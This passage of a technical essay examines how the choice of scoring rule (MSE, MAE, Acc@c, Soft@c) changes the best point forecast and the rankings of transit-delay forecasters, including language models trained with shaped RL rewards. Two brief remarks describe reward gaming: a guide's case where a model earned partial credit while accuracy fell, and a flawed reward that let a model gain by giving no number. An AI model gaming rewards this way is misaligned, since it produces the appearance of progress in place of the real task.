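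**Trimming** discards the largest errors, and sometimes the smallest too. *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk* (2021) includes the trimmed mean among methods that estimate a true average more reliably than the plain average when the data have heavy tails. But if evaluators discard each forecaster's own largest errors, they ignore the forecasters' worst failures and may compare them on different events.

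**The median error** is the tolerance at which the error-tolerance curve reaches 0.5. It is roughly 6 minutes for Llama Instruct and 8 or 9 for the word-fragment SVR, if accuracy rises steadily between the published tolerances. *TS-Fault* (2026), a test of forecasting models on corrupted data, reports medians because a handful of extreme cases dominate the mean. The median does not depend on the size of the errors above it. It also responds little to improvements, and Armstrong and Collopy found medians of little use for refining a forecasting method.

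**Taking logarithms** of the durations before scoring makes errors proportional, so a forecast of 20 minutes for a 10-minute delay is penalized as much as a forecast of 20 hours for a 10-hour delay. Hodson warns that the logarithm of zero is undefined and that replacing zeros with a small number causes trouble if there are many zeros. The transit data include delays recorded as zero minutes.

Evaluators can also report typical and extreme errors separately. *DeeprETA* reports MAE, the median error and the 95th percentile, the error that only 5% of predictions exceed. Its system corrects travel times estimated by Uber's routing engine. One change to how the system represented locations raised its improvement over those estimates from 5.10% to 6.25% in median error, but the improvement at the 95th percentile stayed at 7.99%. Of the eight transit forecasters, only the word-fragment SVR has a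 95th percentile error under two hours. The 95th percentile is much less sensitive than MSE to a single faulty record, but it does not measure how large the worst 5% of errors are.

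## What number should a forecaster report under each score?

Each score has its own best forecast, even when the forecaster's beliefs about an event are settled. Those beliefs form a predictive distribution, a set of probabilities for every possible duration, and a point forecast reduces it to one number. The number with the best expected score is:

- under MSE, the mean of the distribution
- under MAE, the median
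- under Acc@c, the midpoint of the most probable interval of length 2c
- under Soft@c, a point with equal probability within c minutes on either side.

### Where the four answers come from

If the forecaster reports x minutes, the expected squared error is the variance of the distribution plus (mean − x)². The forecaster can't change the variance, so the best report is the mean, which makes the second term zero.

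Under MAE, the forecaster should report the median. Raising the report slightly reduces the error if the event outlasts the report and increases it by the same amount if the event ends sooner. Raising it therefore lowers the expected error as long as the event is more likely than not to outlast the report, which is true only below the median.

Under Acc@c, the best report is the midpoint of the 2c-minute window that contains the most probability. Moving the window up adds some durations at the top and drops some at the bottom. Gneiting points out that the best report is this midpoint rather than the mode, the single most likely duration, which people sometimes give as the answer for a hit-or-miss score. The midpoint approaches the mode only as the band narrows.

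Under Soft@c, raising the report by a minute adds 1/c to the credit for any duration up to c minutes above it and takes 1/c from the credit for any duration up to c minutes below it. The expected gain and loss are equal when the two groups of durations are equally probable. If several reports meet this condition, the forecaster has to compare their expected credit. As the band widens, the best report moves towards the median.

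All four scores have the same best report if the distribution is symmetric with a single peak. Otherwise, the best reports can be far apart. Suppose there is a smoke alert at a station, and the forecaster sees a 60% chance of a false alarm with a delay of 5 to 15 minutes and a 40% chance of a fire with a delay of 95 to 105 minutes, with all durations in each range equally likely. The best report is 10 minutes under Acc@5 and Soft@5, about 13 under MAE and 46 under MSE. Reporting 46 minutes minimizes the expected squared error even though the forecaster sees no chance of a delay between 15 and 95 minutes.

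Kolassa (2020) made this argument in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, a commentary on the M4 forecasting competition. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) extends it to totals, using two independent quantities that each have a mean of 2 and a median of 1.678. The mean of their sum is 4, because means always add up, but the median of their sum is 3.672, which is higher than the 3.356 obtained by adding their medians. If the quantities were the hours needed for two stages of a repair, adding the best MAE forecasts for the stages would give a total too low to be the best MAE forecast for the whole job.

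### One set of beliefs, five reports

A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration is normally distributed, has the hump and long tail typical of durations. Its mean is the median multiplied by exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. A median of 13 minutes and a mean of 42.6, as in the transit data, require a σ of about 1.54. This value is calculated from those two published figures, not fitted to the delays themselves.

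Suppose a forecaster holds these beliefs about every delay. The first column below gives the best reports under five scores, and the other columns give each report's expected scores, with the best in bold.

| Report in minutes | Best under | Soft@5 | Acc@5 | MAE | MSE | Acc@60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | Soft@5 | **0.24** | 0.39 | 39.8 | 19,200 | 0.85 |
| 5.1 | Acc@5 | 0.22 | **0.43** | 38.9 | 19,080 | 0.85 |
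| 13 | MAE | 0.10 | 0.21 | **37.3** | 18,550 | 0.87 |
| 42.6 | MSE | 0.02 | 0.05 | 47.6 | **17,670** | 0.91 |
| 60 | Acc@60 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 58.5 | 17,980 | **0.93** |

The best reports run from 3.5 minutes to an hour, although the forecaster's knowledge is the same in every row.

In this example, the best report under Acc@c is close to c because the most probable window starts almost at zero. With a 5-minute band, that window covers delays of up to about 10 minutes, and with a 60-minute band, delays of up to two hours. Under Acc@120, the forecaster should predict two hours for every delay, even though half of them end within 13 minutes. Soft@c avoids this problem because closer forecasts still score higher. The best report under Soft@60 is about 10 minutes.

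The other score that could be called soft accuracy gives full credit inside the band and behaves more like Acc@c. With a 20-minute band and partial credit for a further 20 minutes, its best report is about 21 minutes, compared with about 7 under Soft@20.

Scores based on relative error produce an even wider range of best reports. When the evaluator divides each error by the actual duration, as MAPE does, the best report is the median after weighting each duration y by 1/y, a rule Gneiting derives. In this example, it is 1.2 minutes. When the evaluator divides by the forecast instead, the weight is y and the best report is about 140 minutes. When the evaluator accepts any forecast within a factor of two of the actual duration, the best report is 13 minutes, because the distribution is symmetric on a logarithmic scale.

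*What Is the Best Point Forecast?* (Rostami-Tabar, 2026) makes the same argument with another lognormal distribution and adds a warning from retail. Some products sell on so few days that their median daily demand is zero. A forecaster who minimises MAE will predict no sales every day, which is useless for deciding how much to stock.

### What the example explains about the transit results

The lognormal example reproduces two of the reversals that Fang and colleagues found among the transit forecasters. Reporting 5.1 minutes instead of 13 doubles Acc@5 but raises both MAE and MSE, and Llama Instruct differs from the word-fragment SVR in the same way. Reporting 42.6 minutes instead of 13 raises MAE but lowers MSE, as the category mean does compared with the language models. Such a reversal is therefore not evidence that one forecaster has information that the other lacks.

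In the example, reporting 5.1 instead of 13 adds 1.6 minutes to MAE and about 530 to MSE, much less than the gaps of 8.9 minutes and 6,269 between Llama Instruct and the SVR.

The choice of report can matter more when beliefs vary from event to event. Suppose a forecaster knows only the type of incident and reports the median for that type instead of the mean. Across the five largest categories, the squared differences between the published means and medians would add about 1,300 to the forecaster's MSE. That is only about a fifth of the gap between Llama Instruct and the SVR.

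The two models could in principle have had equally good information, with Llama Instruct reporting lower numbers. If the word-fragment SVR reported the mean of the same beliefs, Llama Instruct's reports would have to differ from that mean by a root mean square of 79 minutes to produce the gap in MSE. It seems more likely that the SVR also recognised some long delays better. The published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

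The signed errors, which show whether each forecast was too high or too low, could indicate whether the SVR's lower MSE came from better information or from reporting numbers better suited to MSE. In the example, 73% of delays are longer than a report of 5.1 minutes, 50% longer than a report of 13 and 22% longer than a report of 42.6. The average signed error is zero only for the report of 42.6. If Llama Instruct's forecasts were too low in a similar pattern, an analyst could estimate a correction on one set of delays, such as a constant that multiplies every forecast, and apply it to another set. If Llama Instruct's MSE then fell to the SVR's level, the gap came from the choice of number to report. If most of the gap remained, the SVR's forecasts reflected better information about the delays that matter most to MSE.

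The example is only a rough match. Always predicting 42.6 minutes gives an expected MAE of 47.6 minutes and an Acc@60 of 0.91, compared with 50.6 minutes and 0.914 for the global mean in the transit test. But the example implies a standard deviation of 133 minutes, compared with the published 116 minutes for the full data.

### The forecaster who knew the process and lost

Gneiting ran a simulation in which a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the process lost to one with none. The task was to predict the price of a volatile asset one day ahead. On any given day, the price followed a skewed distribution whose median was 0.455 times its mean. A statistician knew the process and always reported the true mean for the day. An optimist always predicted 5, and a pessimist always predicted 0.05. These are their average scores over 100,000 forecasts, where lower is better:

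| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error as a share of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician, reporting the mean | **5.07** | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist, always 5 | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist, always 0.05 | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |
| Statistician, best report for each score | **5.07** | **0.86** | **0.75** |

The pessimist narrowly beat the statistician on absolute error, and the optimist won on relative error, though neither knew anything about the day's price. The statistician lost because the mean was the wrong number to report under those scores. In the last row, the statistician has the same knowledge but reports the median under absolute error and 2.366 times the mean under relative error, and wins on all three scores.

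The simulation is an unusually harsh test because the distribution is very skewed and the pessimist's constant forecast suits it. But it shows that an ignorant forecaster can get a lower MAE than a perfectly informed one who reports something other than the median.

### Announce the score or name the quantity

A score is called "consistent" for a quantity, such as the mean, if no other report has a better expected score than that quantity, whatever the forecaster believes. It is "strictly consistent" if every other report has a worse expected score. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean if the variance is finite, and absolute error is consistent for the median.

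Gneiting recommends that whoever asks for forecasts either announce the score in advance, so that forecasters can work out the best number to report, or name the quantity wanted and use a score that is consistent for it. Gneiting does not consider it meaningful to ask for a prediction and apply some common score afterwards. The software developers who attached at least four different meanings to their own predictions had been told neither the score nor the quantity wanted.

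Surveys of economists often only hint at which number to report. Patton (2019) notes in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* that the US Survey of Professional Forecasters asks what respondents "expect" inflation to be, which a statistician would read as a request for the mean. The older Livingston survey asks only for a forecast.

Using several scores is fine if they are all consistent for the quantity requested. Otherwise, Gneiting suggests letting contestants submit a different number for each score. The US Census Bureau planned to judge its population estimates by RMSE and MAPE, among other measures. Gneiting objects that its staff could not minimise both with one set of estimates, because the two scores reward different quantities. The transit comparison has the same problem because it applies twelve scores to a single number from each model.

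*Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) points out that choosing a score after seeing the results carries the same danger as choosing a band after seeing them.

Forecasters can also avoid choosing a single number by reporting the whole predictive distribution, from which the evaluator can calculate the best number for any score. The evaluator then needs a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect their best score when they report the distribution they believe. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) simulates one forecaster who reports the correct distribution given the best information and another who has the same information but is biased towards pessimism. Two proper rules ranked the correct forecaster first, but an improper rule ranked the pessimist first.

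### Quantities that no score can reward

Some quantities a forecaster could report have no strictly consistent score. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if it has at least one.

If two distributions have the same value of an elicitable quantity, any mixture of them must have that value too. This condition rules out many quantities, including the variance. An event certain to last 10 minutes has a variance of zero, and so does one certain to last 20, but a fair coin toss between them has a variance of 25. The average duration of the longest 5% of events is not elicitable either, as Gneiting showed for the equivalent measure of financial risk.

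An evaluator can recover some of these quantities indirectly. For example, if a forecaster reports the mean duration and the mean squared duration, the evaluator can calculate the variance from them.

The mode passes the mixture test but is not elicitable for continuous durations. Heinrich proved this in 2014, using distributions with a tall peak that contained almost no probability. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, 2021) extended the result to smooth distributions with only one peak, which are more realistic.

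The proof starts with two nearly flat distributions over the same range, one with a slight peak at 10 minutes and the other with a slight peak at 20. A score that rewarded the mode would have to give a report of 10 the better expected score under the first distribution, and a report of 20 the better one under the second. As the peaks shrink, both distributions approach the same flat one, so the two reports must have equal expected scores under it. The same argument applies to every range and every pair of reports, so the score can't depend on the report.

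The midpoint of the most probable interval of fixed length is elicitable, because reporting it maximizes expected Acc@c. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) proved in *Scoring Interval Forecasts* that Acc@c is the only score with this property, apart from versions that change its scale or add a term the forecaster can't influence. This is unusual, since the mean and the median each have infinitely many consistent scores. An evaluator who wants the most probable 10-minute window therefore has to use a hit-or-miss score with a 5-minute band. Soft@5 looks similar, but in the lognormal example the best report is 3.5 minutes under Soft@5 and 5.1 under Acc@5.

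For durations recorded in whole minutes, the mode is elicitable after all. A score that gives credit only for an exact match rewards it.

An elicitable quantity can still be hard to estimate. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, discuss simulations in which Heinrich sampled from a distribution with two peaks of different heights and estimated the most probable interval of each of six lengths. For every length, the estimate was closer to the higher peak than to the lower one in at most 438 of 1,000 trials. Dearborn and Frongillo obtained similar results when they measured the distance to the true midpoint instead.

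The smoke alert shows why. If the chance of a false alarm falls from 51% to 49%, the best report under Acc@5 jumps from 10 minutes to 100, while the mean rises by less than two minutes. A forecaster working from a few dozen past alerts could easily choose the wrong one of those two reports. Dearborn and Frongillo also proved that, unlike the variance, the mode and the most probable interval cannot be calculated from any fixed list of ordinary summaries, such as means and quantiles.

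### When scores for the same quantity disagree

Specifying which quantity to report does not always determine how forecasters rank. The median, for example, has many consistent scores, including MAE and the average absolute difference between the logarithms of the forecast and the outcome. Two forecasters who both honestly report their medians can rank in one order under MAE and the opposite order under the other score.

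Suppose minor delays last 2 or 20 minutes and major ones last 200 or 300, with all four equally common. Forecasters J and K can both tell a minor delay from a major one. J also knows the exact length of each minor delay, and K knows the exact length of each major one. A forecaster who is unsure between two durations reports a number between them, and any such number is a median.

| Forecaster | MAE in minutes | Average error in logarithms |
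|---|---|---|
| J, who knows the minor delays | 25 | **0.10** |
| K, who knows the major delays | **4.5** | 0.58 |

Both have reported exactly what was asked. They have different information, and the two scores put different values on it.

According to Patton, all scores consistent for the same quantity will, given enough data, rank two forecasters the same way if one has all the other's information and more, both use correct models, and neither model has errors from estimating its parameters on limited data. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the score. In Patton's data on US inflation, the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts beat the Survey of Professional Forecasters on squared error, and that survey beat the Michigan survey of consumers. The rankings switched under other scores that are also consistent for the mean but penalise errors in one direction more heavily.

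Patton therefore accepts only the first half of Gneiting's advice and argues that forecasters need to know the exact score. This seems right for duration forecasts. The transit models used different features, had limited training data and were certainly not correct in every detail, so none of the three conditions is likely to hold.

The conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) identifies cases where one forecaster wins under every score consistent for the mean even though each knows things that the other doesn't. Suppose that, for both forecasters, delays forecast at 30 minutes average 30 minutes, and likewise for every other forecast. The forecaster whose forecasts are more spread out, in a sense that the paper makes precise, then wins under all of these scores. The forecasts are more spread out because this forecaster distinguishes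 better between short and long delays.

*Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) proves that, for one way of averaging sets of proportions that add up to 1, every consistent score ranks two forecasters in the same order, however poor their models are, but this agreement is not guaranteed for durations.

Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, provide a way to check real forecasts of the median. They choose a threshold, such as 30 minutes, and calculate how often the forecast and the outcome fall on opposite sides of it. They plot this share against the threshold to get a curve for each forecaster, and call the plot a Murphy diagram. Every score consistent for the median is a weighted area under the curve. MAE weights all thresholds equally, and the logarithmic score weights a threshold of t minutes by 1/t.

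J's forecast is on the wrong side of the threshold a quarter of the time for thresholds between 200 and 300 minutes, and K's is a quarter of the time for thresholds between 2 and 20 minutes. K's range is shorter in minutes, but the logarithmic score gives it more weight. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster does at least as well under every score consistent for the median. If the curves cross, as J's and K's do, the evaluator has to decide which thresholds matter.

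## What happens when a model is trained on one score and judged by another?

Training a model on a score moves its predictions towards the values expected to do best on that score. When models trained on different scores are compared on a single test score, one may come out ahead only because its training was closer to the test. In the transit study, Fang and colleagues trained the language models in the main results to earn credit for predictions within a tolerance band, and trained most of the regressors to minimise squared error. They then used Acc@5 as the main score for both.

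### Three rewards

Fang and colleagues had each language model predict the same delay eight times and gave each prediction a reward. The study compares three rewards, where e is the absolute error and δ is the half-width of the training band:

- negative absolute error, −e, which is MAE with the sign reversed
- a binary reward of 1 if e is less than δ and 0 otherwise, which is Acc@δ except when the error is exactly δ
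- a shaped reward of 1 − (e/δ)^α inside the band and 0 outside it.

The exponent α controls how credit falls as the error grows. With α = 1 it falls in a straight line, and the shaped reward is Soft@δ. With α = 2 it falls slowly near zero error and steeply near the edge of the band, and with α = 0.5 it does the opposite. As α grows, (e/δ)^α shrinks towards zero for every error inside the band, so the shaped reward approaches the binary reward.

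The table below gives the rewards for a 10-minute band. The last column shows the best report for the forecaster in the lognormal example, calculated from the formulas.

| Reward | Error of 1 | Error of 5 | Error of 9 | Error of 200 | Error of 2,000 | Best report, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped, α = 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Shaped, α = 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
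| Shaped, α = 2 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Binary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Negative absolute error | −1 | −5 | −9 | −200 | −2,000 | 13 |

*Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (2025) uses a similar reward to train models to read numbers from charts. The credit falls along a curve like the one for α = 2 and reaches zero at a relative error of 2%.

The binary and shaped rewards are the same for an error of 200 minutes as for one of 2,000, so training doesn't push the model toward the smaller error. Only the part of the error-tolerance curve up to δ affects the reward. Errors of more than two hours, which account for at least 92% of Llama Instruct's MSE, are far beyond δ. If all eight predictions for a long delay miss the band, they all receive zero reward and the model learns nothing from that delay. DAPO, the algorithm used to train all four language models in the main results,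 discards such delays, along with those where all eight predictions fall within the band.

### Changing the band and the exponent

Fang and colleagues retrained Llama Instruct with other settings. The changes below are relative to its run in the main results, which used a 10-minute band and α = 2. A negative change in MAE or MSE is an improvement.

| New setting | MAE | MSE | Acc@5 | Soft@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
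| α = 1 | −3.9% | −1.9% | −3.7% | −12.2% |
| α = 0.5 | −9.2% | −1.8% | −7.4% | −23.2% |
| 30-minute band | −2.9% | −1.9% | −11.3% | −12.4% |
| 30-minute band and α = 1 | −4.1% | −1.9% | −11.6% | −12.8% |
| 60-minute band and α = 0.5 | −9.2% | −1.9% | −7.8% | −23.6% |

Widening the band to 30 minutes had the effect expected from the best reports. In the lognormal example, it raises the best report from 6 minutes to 12, which is close to the median. That lowers the expected MAE by about 3% and also lowers Acc@5.

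Lowering α from 2 to 0.5 reduced Llama Instruct's Soft@5 by almost a quarter and improved its MAE, the opposite of the predicted effect. In the example, the best report is slightly lower with α = 0.5 than with α = 2, which should improve Soft@5 and make MAE a little worse. The average error among the model's 5-minute hits also rose, from 2.7 minutes to 3.1, although the new reward gave a larger advantage to near-exact predictions.

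The improvement in MAE is also hard to explain. Soft@120 barely changed, so nearly all of the improvement, about 3.7 minutes, came from the part of the errors beyond two hours, which affects neither reward. Each minute of error beyond two hours adds at least 240 to the squared error, so MSE should have fallen by nearly 900, but it fell by only about 350. Either a few of the most extreme errors grew while the others shrank, or the published row contains a mistake.

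Some of the smaller changes may be noise, because the study reports the effects of some switches twice, with different figures. Changing Qwen Instruct's training algorithm from DAPO to GRPO lowers Acc@5 by 2.4% in one place and raises it by 0.2% in another. Replacing Qwen Instruct with DeepSeek distill lowers Acc@5 by either 4.9% or 0.9%. A change of three or four per cent in Acc@5 is therefore weak evidence about a reward's effect.

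### Changing the reward or the prompt

A second set of runs starts from Qwen Instruct with a 30-minute band and α = 1, so its original reward is Soft@30.

| Change | MAE | MSE | Acc@5 | Acc@30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative absolute error as the reward | +2.3% | +1.8% | −2.9% | −1.0% |
| Binary reward | +5.4% | +2.5% | −10.6% | −4.3% |
| Table of past durations in the prompt | −11.0% | −17.0% | −8.9% | +0.6% |

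Training on negative absolute error produced a slightly worse MAE than training on Soft@30. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the unlimited penalty, which makes training unstable. Suppose the errors of eight predictions are 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 1,000 minutes. Both training algorithms subtract the average of the eight rewards from each reward and divide by the standard deviation. Under negative absolute error, the 5-minute error then gets a normalized reward of 0.39 and the 11-minute error 0.37, so training hardly distinguishes between them. Under Soft@30, they get 0.77 and −0.03.

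This reward was also flawed because it counted an answer without a readable number as an error of δ, here 30 minutes. About a fifth of Qwen Instruct's predictions in the main results had larger errors than that, so a model could have gained by giving no number whenever it expected a large error. However, few answers lacked a number by the end of training.

The table of past durations gave the mean, quartiles and range for each type of incident. The reward did not change, so the large improvement in MSE came from the information in the prompt. DeepSeek distill shows the same pattern, but its row in the study changes both the model and the prompt. With the effect of the model divided out, MAE improves by 4.6% and MSE by 8.4%, while Acc@5 falls by 10.4%. A model can therefore make fewer large errors but become less accurate within narrow bands, without any change to the score it is trained on.

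### Why the binary reward did worse

The binary reward had a 30-minute band here, so it matches Acc@5 less closely than it seems to. A prediction that is 29 minutes off gets the same reward as an exact one, and the best report under this reward in the lognormal example is about 30 minutes. The wide band may explain part of the fall in Acc@5, but not why Acc@30, which is nearly the same score as the reward, fell by 4.3%. Acc@30 was also 4.5% lower with the binary reward under GRPO.

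A more general problem is that the model learns only from differences between its predictions for the same event. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that if a share p of these predictions are hits, training gives each hit a weight of √((1 − p)/p) and each miss a weight of −√(p/(1 − p)). With one hit among eight predictions, the hit has a weight of about 2.6 and each miss has a weight of about −0.4. If all eight are hits or all eight are misses, the model learns nothing from that event.

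With a narrow band, most groups would contain only misses at first. Before training, the models hit the 5-minute band about 6% to 9% of the time with the prompt used here. At a 7% hit rate, eight independent predictions would all miss more than half the time (0.93⁸ is 0.56). A wide band produces more hits, but the binary reward is the same for every hit. The shaped reward can use a wide band and still be higher for closer hits, though it also gives no guidance when every prediction falls outside the band.

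The same problem arises with other tasks. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), a pass-or-fail reward was above zero for only 0.35% of 6,000 answers, compared with 62.2% for a linear one. In *REAL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to grade text with a number. They got the best results by using only the questions that the model answered correctly in some but not all of its eight attempts.

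*SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), which trains models to solve planning and optimisation problems, gives different rewards to different kinds of failure. Its full design beat a binary reward by 10.35 percentage points when the model had one attempt at each problem. The design also excludes answers cut off by the length limit, so the different rewards for failure may not account for all of the gain.

One risk of partial credit is that a model can find ways to earn it without getting closer to the right answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a case where this happened, and the graded reward stayed at 0.50 while accuracy fell. This is less likely when the credit depends only on the distance from a recorded duration, as in the transit study.

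### The regressors' training

Training on squared error pulls most of the regressors' predictions towards the mean. Support vector regression (SVR) instead minimises the average of max(e − ε, 0), where e is the absolute error and ε is the largest error it ignores, plus a penalty on complicated models.

This penalty is the area between the error-tolerance curve and 1 at all tolerances above ε. SVR training therefore depends on the whole curve except the very start, while the shaped reward depends only on the part up to δ.

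The best report under SVR's penalty is the duration that the event is as likely to exceed by more than ε minutes as to fall short of by more than ε minutes. When ε is zero, this is the median. In the lognormal example, raising ε to 5 minutes moves the best report only from 13 minutes to about 14.

The regressors that used the extracted features allow a fairly clean comparison. The figures for linear regression and random forest are calculated from the published percentage changes.

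| Regressor | Training penalty | MAE | MSE | Acc@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVR | Absolute error beyond ε | 35.7 | 17,700 | 0.334 |
| Linear regression | Squared error | 41.7 | 15,400 | 0.226 |
| Random forest | Squared error | 41.7 | 15,400 | 0.226 |

SVR has a better MAE and Acc@5 than linear regression but a worse MSE, as one would expect from predictions closer to the median. The training penalty is a more likely explanation than SVR's ability to fit more complicated patterns, because a random forest can also fit such patterns and its scores are almost identical to those of linear regression.

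None of the regressors was trained for accuracy within a narrow band, but it would not be hard to build one that was. A nearest-neighbour regressor averages the durations of the most similar past delays. It could instead report the midpoint of the 10-minute window that contains the most of those durations. This would target Acc@5 directly without using any new information. Its results would help show how much of Llama Instruct's lead on Acc@5 comes from training for a similar score. The word-fragment SVR's lead on MAE may also come partly from its training.

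### Training a language model's numbers for a score

Language models write numbers as text, and ordinary training rewards them for matching the text. If the true value is 100, 101 and 200 can count as equally wrong, since each has one incorrect digit. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token-level Supervision*, instead based the reward on the squared error of the whole number. Across 100 prediction tasks, this lowered the average RMSE from 0.533 to 0.515.

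They also predicted how long programs take to run on a graphics processor. Further training on the text of the numbers slightly improved the model's ranking of the programs by speed, raising the rank correlation from 0.536 to 0.555. But RMSE rose from 1.1 to 16.4, presumably because of a few very large errors. The squared-error reward raised the correlation to 0.598 and left RMSE at 1.1, which is no better than predicting the average for every program.

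The reward in that test matched RMSE only loosely. Chen and colleagues transformed the running times to follow a normal distribution, then capped the penalty, so that extreme values would not dominate training. They also used the median of 64 sampled answers as the prediction, although the mean is the best choice under RMSE.

A reward based on distance from the correct number does not help if the model's attempts all produce the same number. Zhang and colleagues compared rewards by the correlation between the model's grades and the correct ones, averaged over four tests and scaled so that 100 is perfect. The model began at 63.2. A reward for exact matches raised this to 64.1, and a squared-error reward on the model's chosen number raised it to 63.4. Many attempts had already reached the correct grade, so they earned identical rewards.

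Their own method raised the figure to 67.9. It averages all possible grades, weighted by the probability the model gives to each, and applies squared error to that average. Two attempts that both lead to a grade of 5 can therefore still earn different rewards. But the exact-match reward did slightly better on the test most similar to the training data (93.7 against 93.2).

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards can also change which number is best to report. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that this step makes models overconfident when they predict uncertain events. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that the step changes the best number to report unless the rewards have the same spread for every possible outcome. In one test by Chen and colleagues, removing the step raised the share of variance explained from 0.587 to 0.609.

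For durations, dividing the rewards by their spread can turn training for the mean into training for the median. Suppose a model's eight predictions are all close to 20 minutes. If the delay lasts 600 minutes, raising a prediction by a minute reduces its squared error by about 1,160. If the delay lasts 10 minutes, lowering a prediction by a minute reduces its squared error by about 20. The spread of the eight rewards differs by the same factor, so after the division both delays push the predictions equally hard, the long one up and the short one down. These pushes balance when half of the delays are longer than the prediction, which makes the prediction the median.

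### Choosing an answer from many samples

A forecaster can also adapt a language model to a score without retraining the model. Models usually output their most probable answer, which suits a score that rewards only exact matches. In *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) sampled 16 answers to each question and used the mean of those answers for squared error or the median for absolute error.

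Suppose a model gives ten answers for the length of a delay: 6, 7, 8, 9, 12, 15, 20, 45, 60 and 120 minutes. The best single prediction is about 30 minutes under MSE, anything from 12 to 15 under MAE, and about 10.5 under Acc@5, because the window from 5.5 to 15.5 contains six of the ten answers.

Lukasik and colleagues found that the gains were smaller for larger models. In predicting the star ratings of product reviews, taking the median lowered a small model's MAE from 0.495 to 0.474, but a large model's only from 0.294 to 0.291. Sampling also takes more computing time, as *RELISH* (2026) points out. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) avoids the extra computation by estimating the mean and median of a model's answers from its internal state.

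Sampling works only if the answers vary about as much as the real outcomes do. Training on a score for single predictions tends to remove that variation, because the model earns the highest average reward by giving the same best prediction every time. In Chen and colleagues' 100 tasks, using the mean instead of the median lowered RMSE by 0.016 before training on the squared-error reward, but by only 0.004 afterwards. In the transit study, Llama Instruct's answers also became much less varied during training, so averaging many of them might not recover the long delays it had learned not to predict.

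Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, preserve the variation by scoring all of a model's answers to a question together. The score is the answers' MAE minus half the average distance between them, and each answer earns credit for how much it lowers this score. If the true value is 5 and the answers are 3, 4 and 8, squared error would rank the 8 last. With this method, the 8 earns as much credit as the 4 and about three times as much as the 3, because it is the only answer above the true value.

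Park and colleagues checked how often the true value fell inside intervals meant to contain it 90% of the time. Across five datasets, the actual percentage differed from 90% by an average of 42 percentage points for models trained on squared error and 3 points for models trained on the new score. On program running times, models trained on the new score also had a slightly lower MAE, 0.011 milliseconds against 0.012. They used the mean of 32 samples as each prediction, although the median would have been better for MAE.

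## How often does the choice of score change the ranking?

How often the ranking changes varies widely across published comparisons. In the New York transit study, switching from Acc@5 to MSE reversed the order of 21 of the 28 pairs of forecasters. In one test on retail sales, switching from squared to absolute error reversed none. Few of these comparisons concern durations, and some apparent reversals have other causes, such as badly formatted answers or a small sample.

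### Questions about dates and durations

*Time to Revisit Exact Match* (Abbood, Meng and Collier, 2025) scored six language models on 3,434 questions whose answers are dates or durations. About half came from Test of Time, a set of invented problems in reasoning about time, and the rest from TempTabQA, which asks about tables on Wikipedia. The questions have known answers, so they test knowledge and arithmetic rather than forecasting, but they raise the same problem of how much a large error should count.

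The usual score for such questions is exact match, which is Acc@c with a band of zero width. If the correct answer is 8 hours, answers of 9 hours and 900 hours both score zero. Abbood and colleagues compared exact match with two scores that depend on the size of the error. The first, a relative error called sMAPE, divides the distance between the model's answer and the correct answer by their sum, so it runs from 0% to 100%. The second, a scaled error, divides that distance by how far the correct answers to similar questions typically lie from their average. For example, one model dated the racing driver Jenson Button's first championship to 2018 instead of 2009. This nine-year error became a scaled error of 5.12 because the correct answers to similar questions lie close together.

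Each model answered every question twice, once with worked examples in the prompt and once without. The table averages the published results over both prompts and four subsets of questions, which makes eight runs per model.

| Model | Exact match | sMAPE | Scaled error | Scaled error without one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | **71.8%** | 11.5% | **1.3** | **0.2** |
| Phi-4 | 69.7% | 12.4% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
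| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.5% | **8.4%** | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.0% | 13.7% | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 57.4% | 16.3% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.0% | 23.6% | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Llama-3.3-70B ranks first on exact match and Qwen2.5-14B ranks first on sMAPE, while the other five models stay in the same order. In one of its worst errors, Llama-3.3-70B answered 0.057 when asked how many days the helicopter Ingenuity took to reach Mars. The expected answer was 418. Exact match treats this error the same as an answer of 417, but its sMAPE is close to the maximum of 100%.

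However, Qwen2.5-14B's lead may come from formatting. sMAPE also counts an answer that the scoring software cannot read as a 100% error. On the Wikipedia questions, 4% of Llama-3.3-70B's answers were unreadable with worked examples and 18% without them. Without the examples, its sMAPE rose by almost exactly the same amount, from about 7% to 21%. Only about 2% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers were unreadable without examples. If each model's rate of unreadable answers were the same on all kinds of question, those answers would account for Qwen2.5-14B's whole lead.

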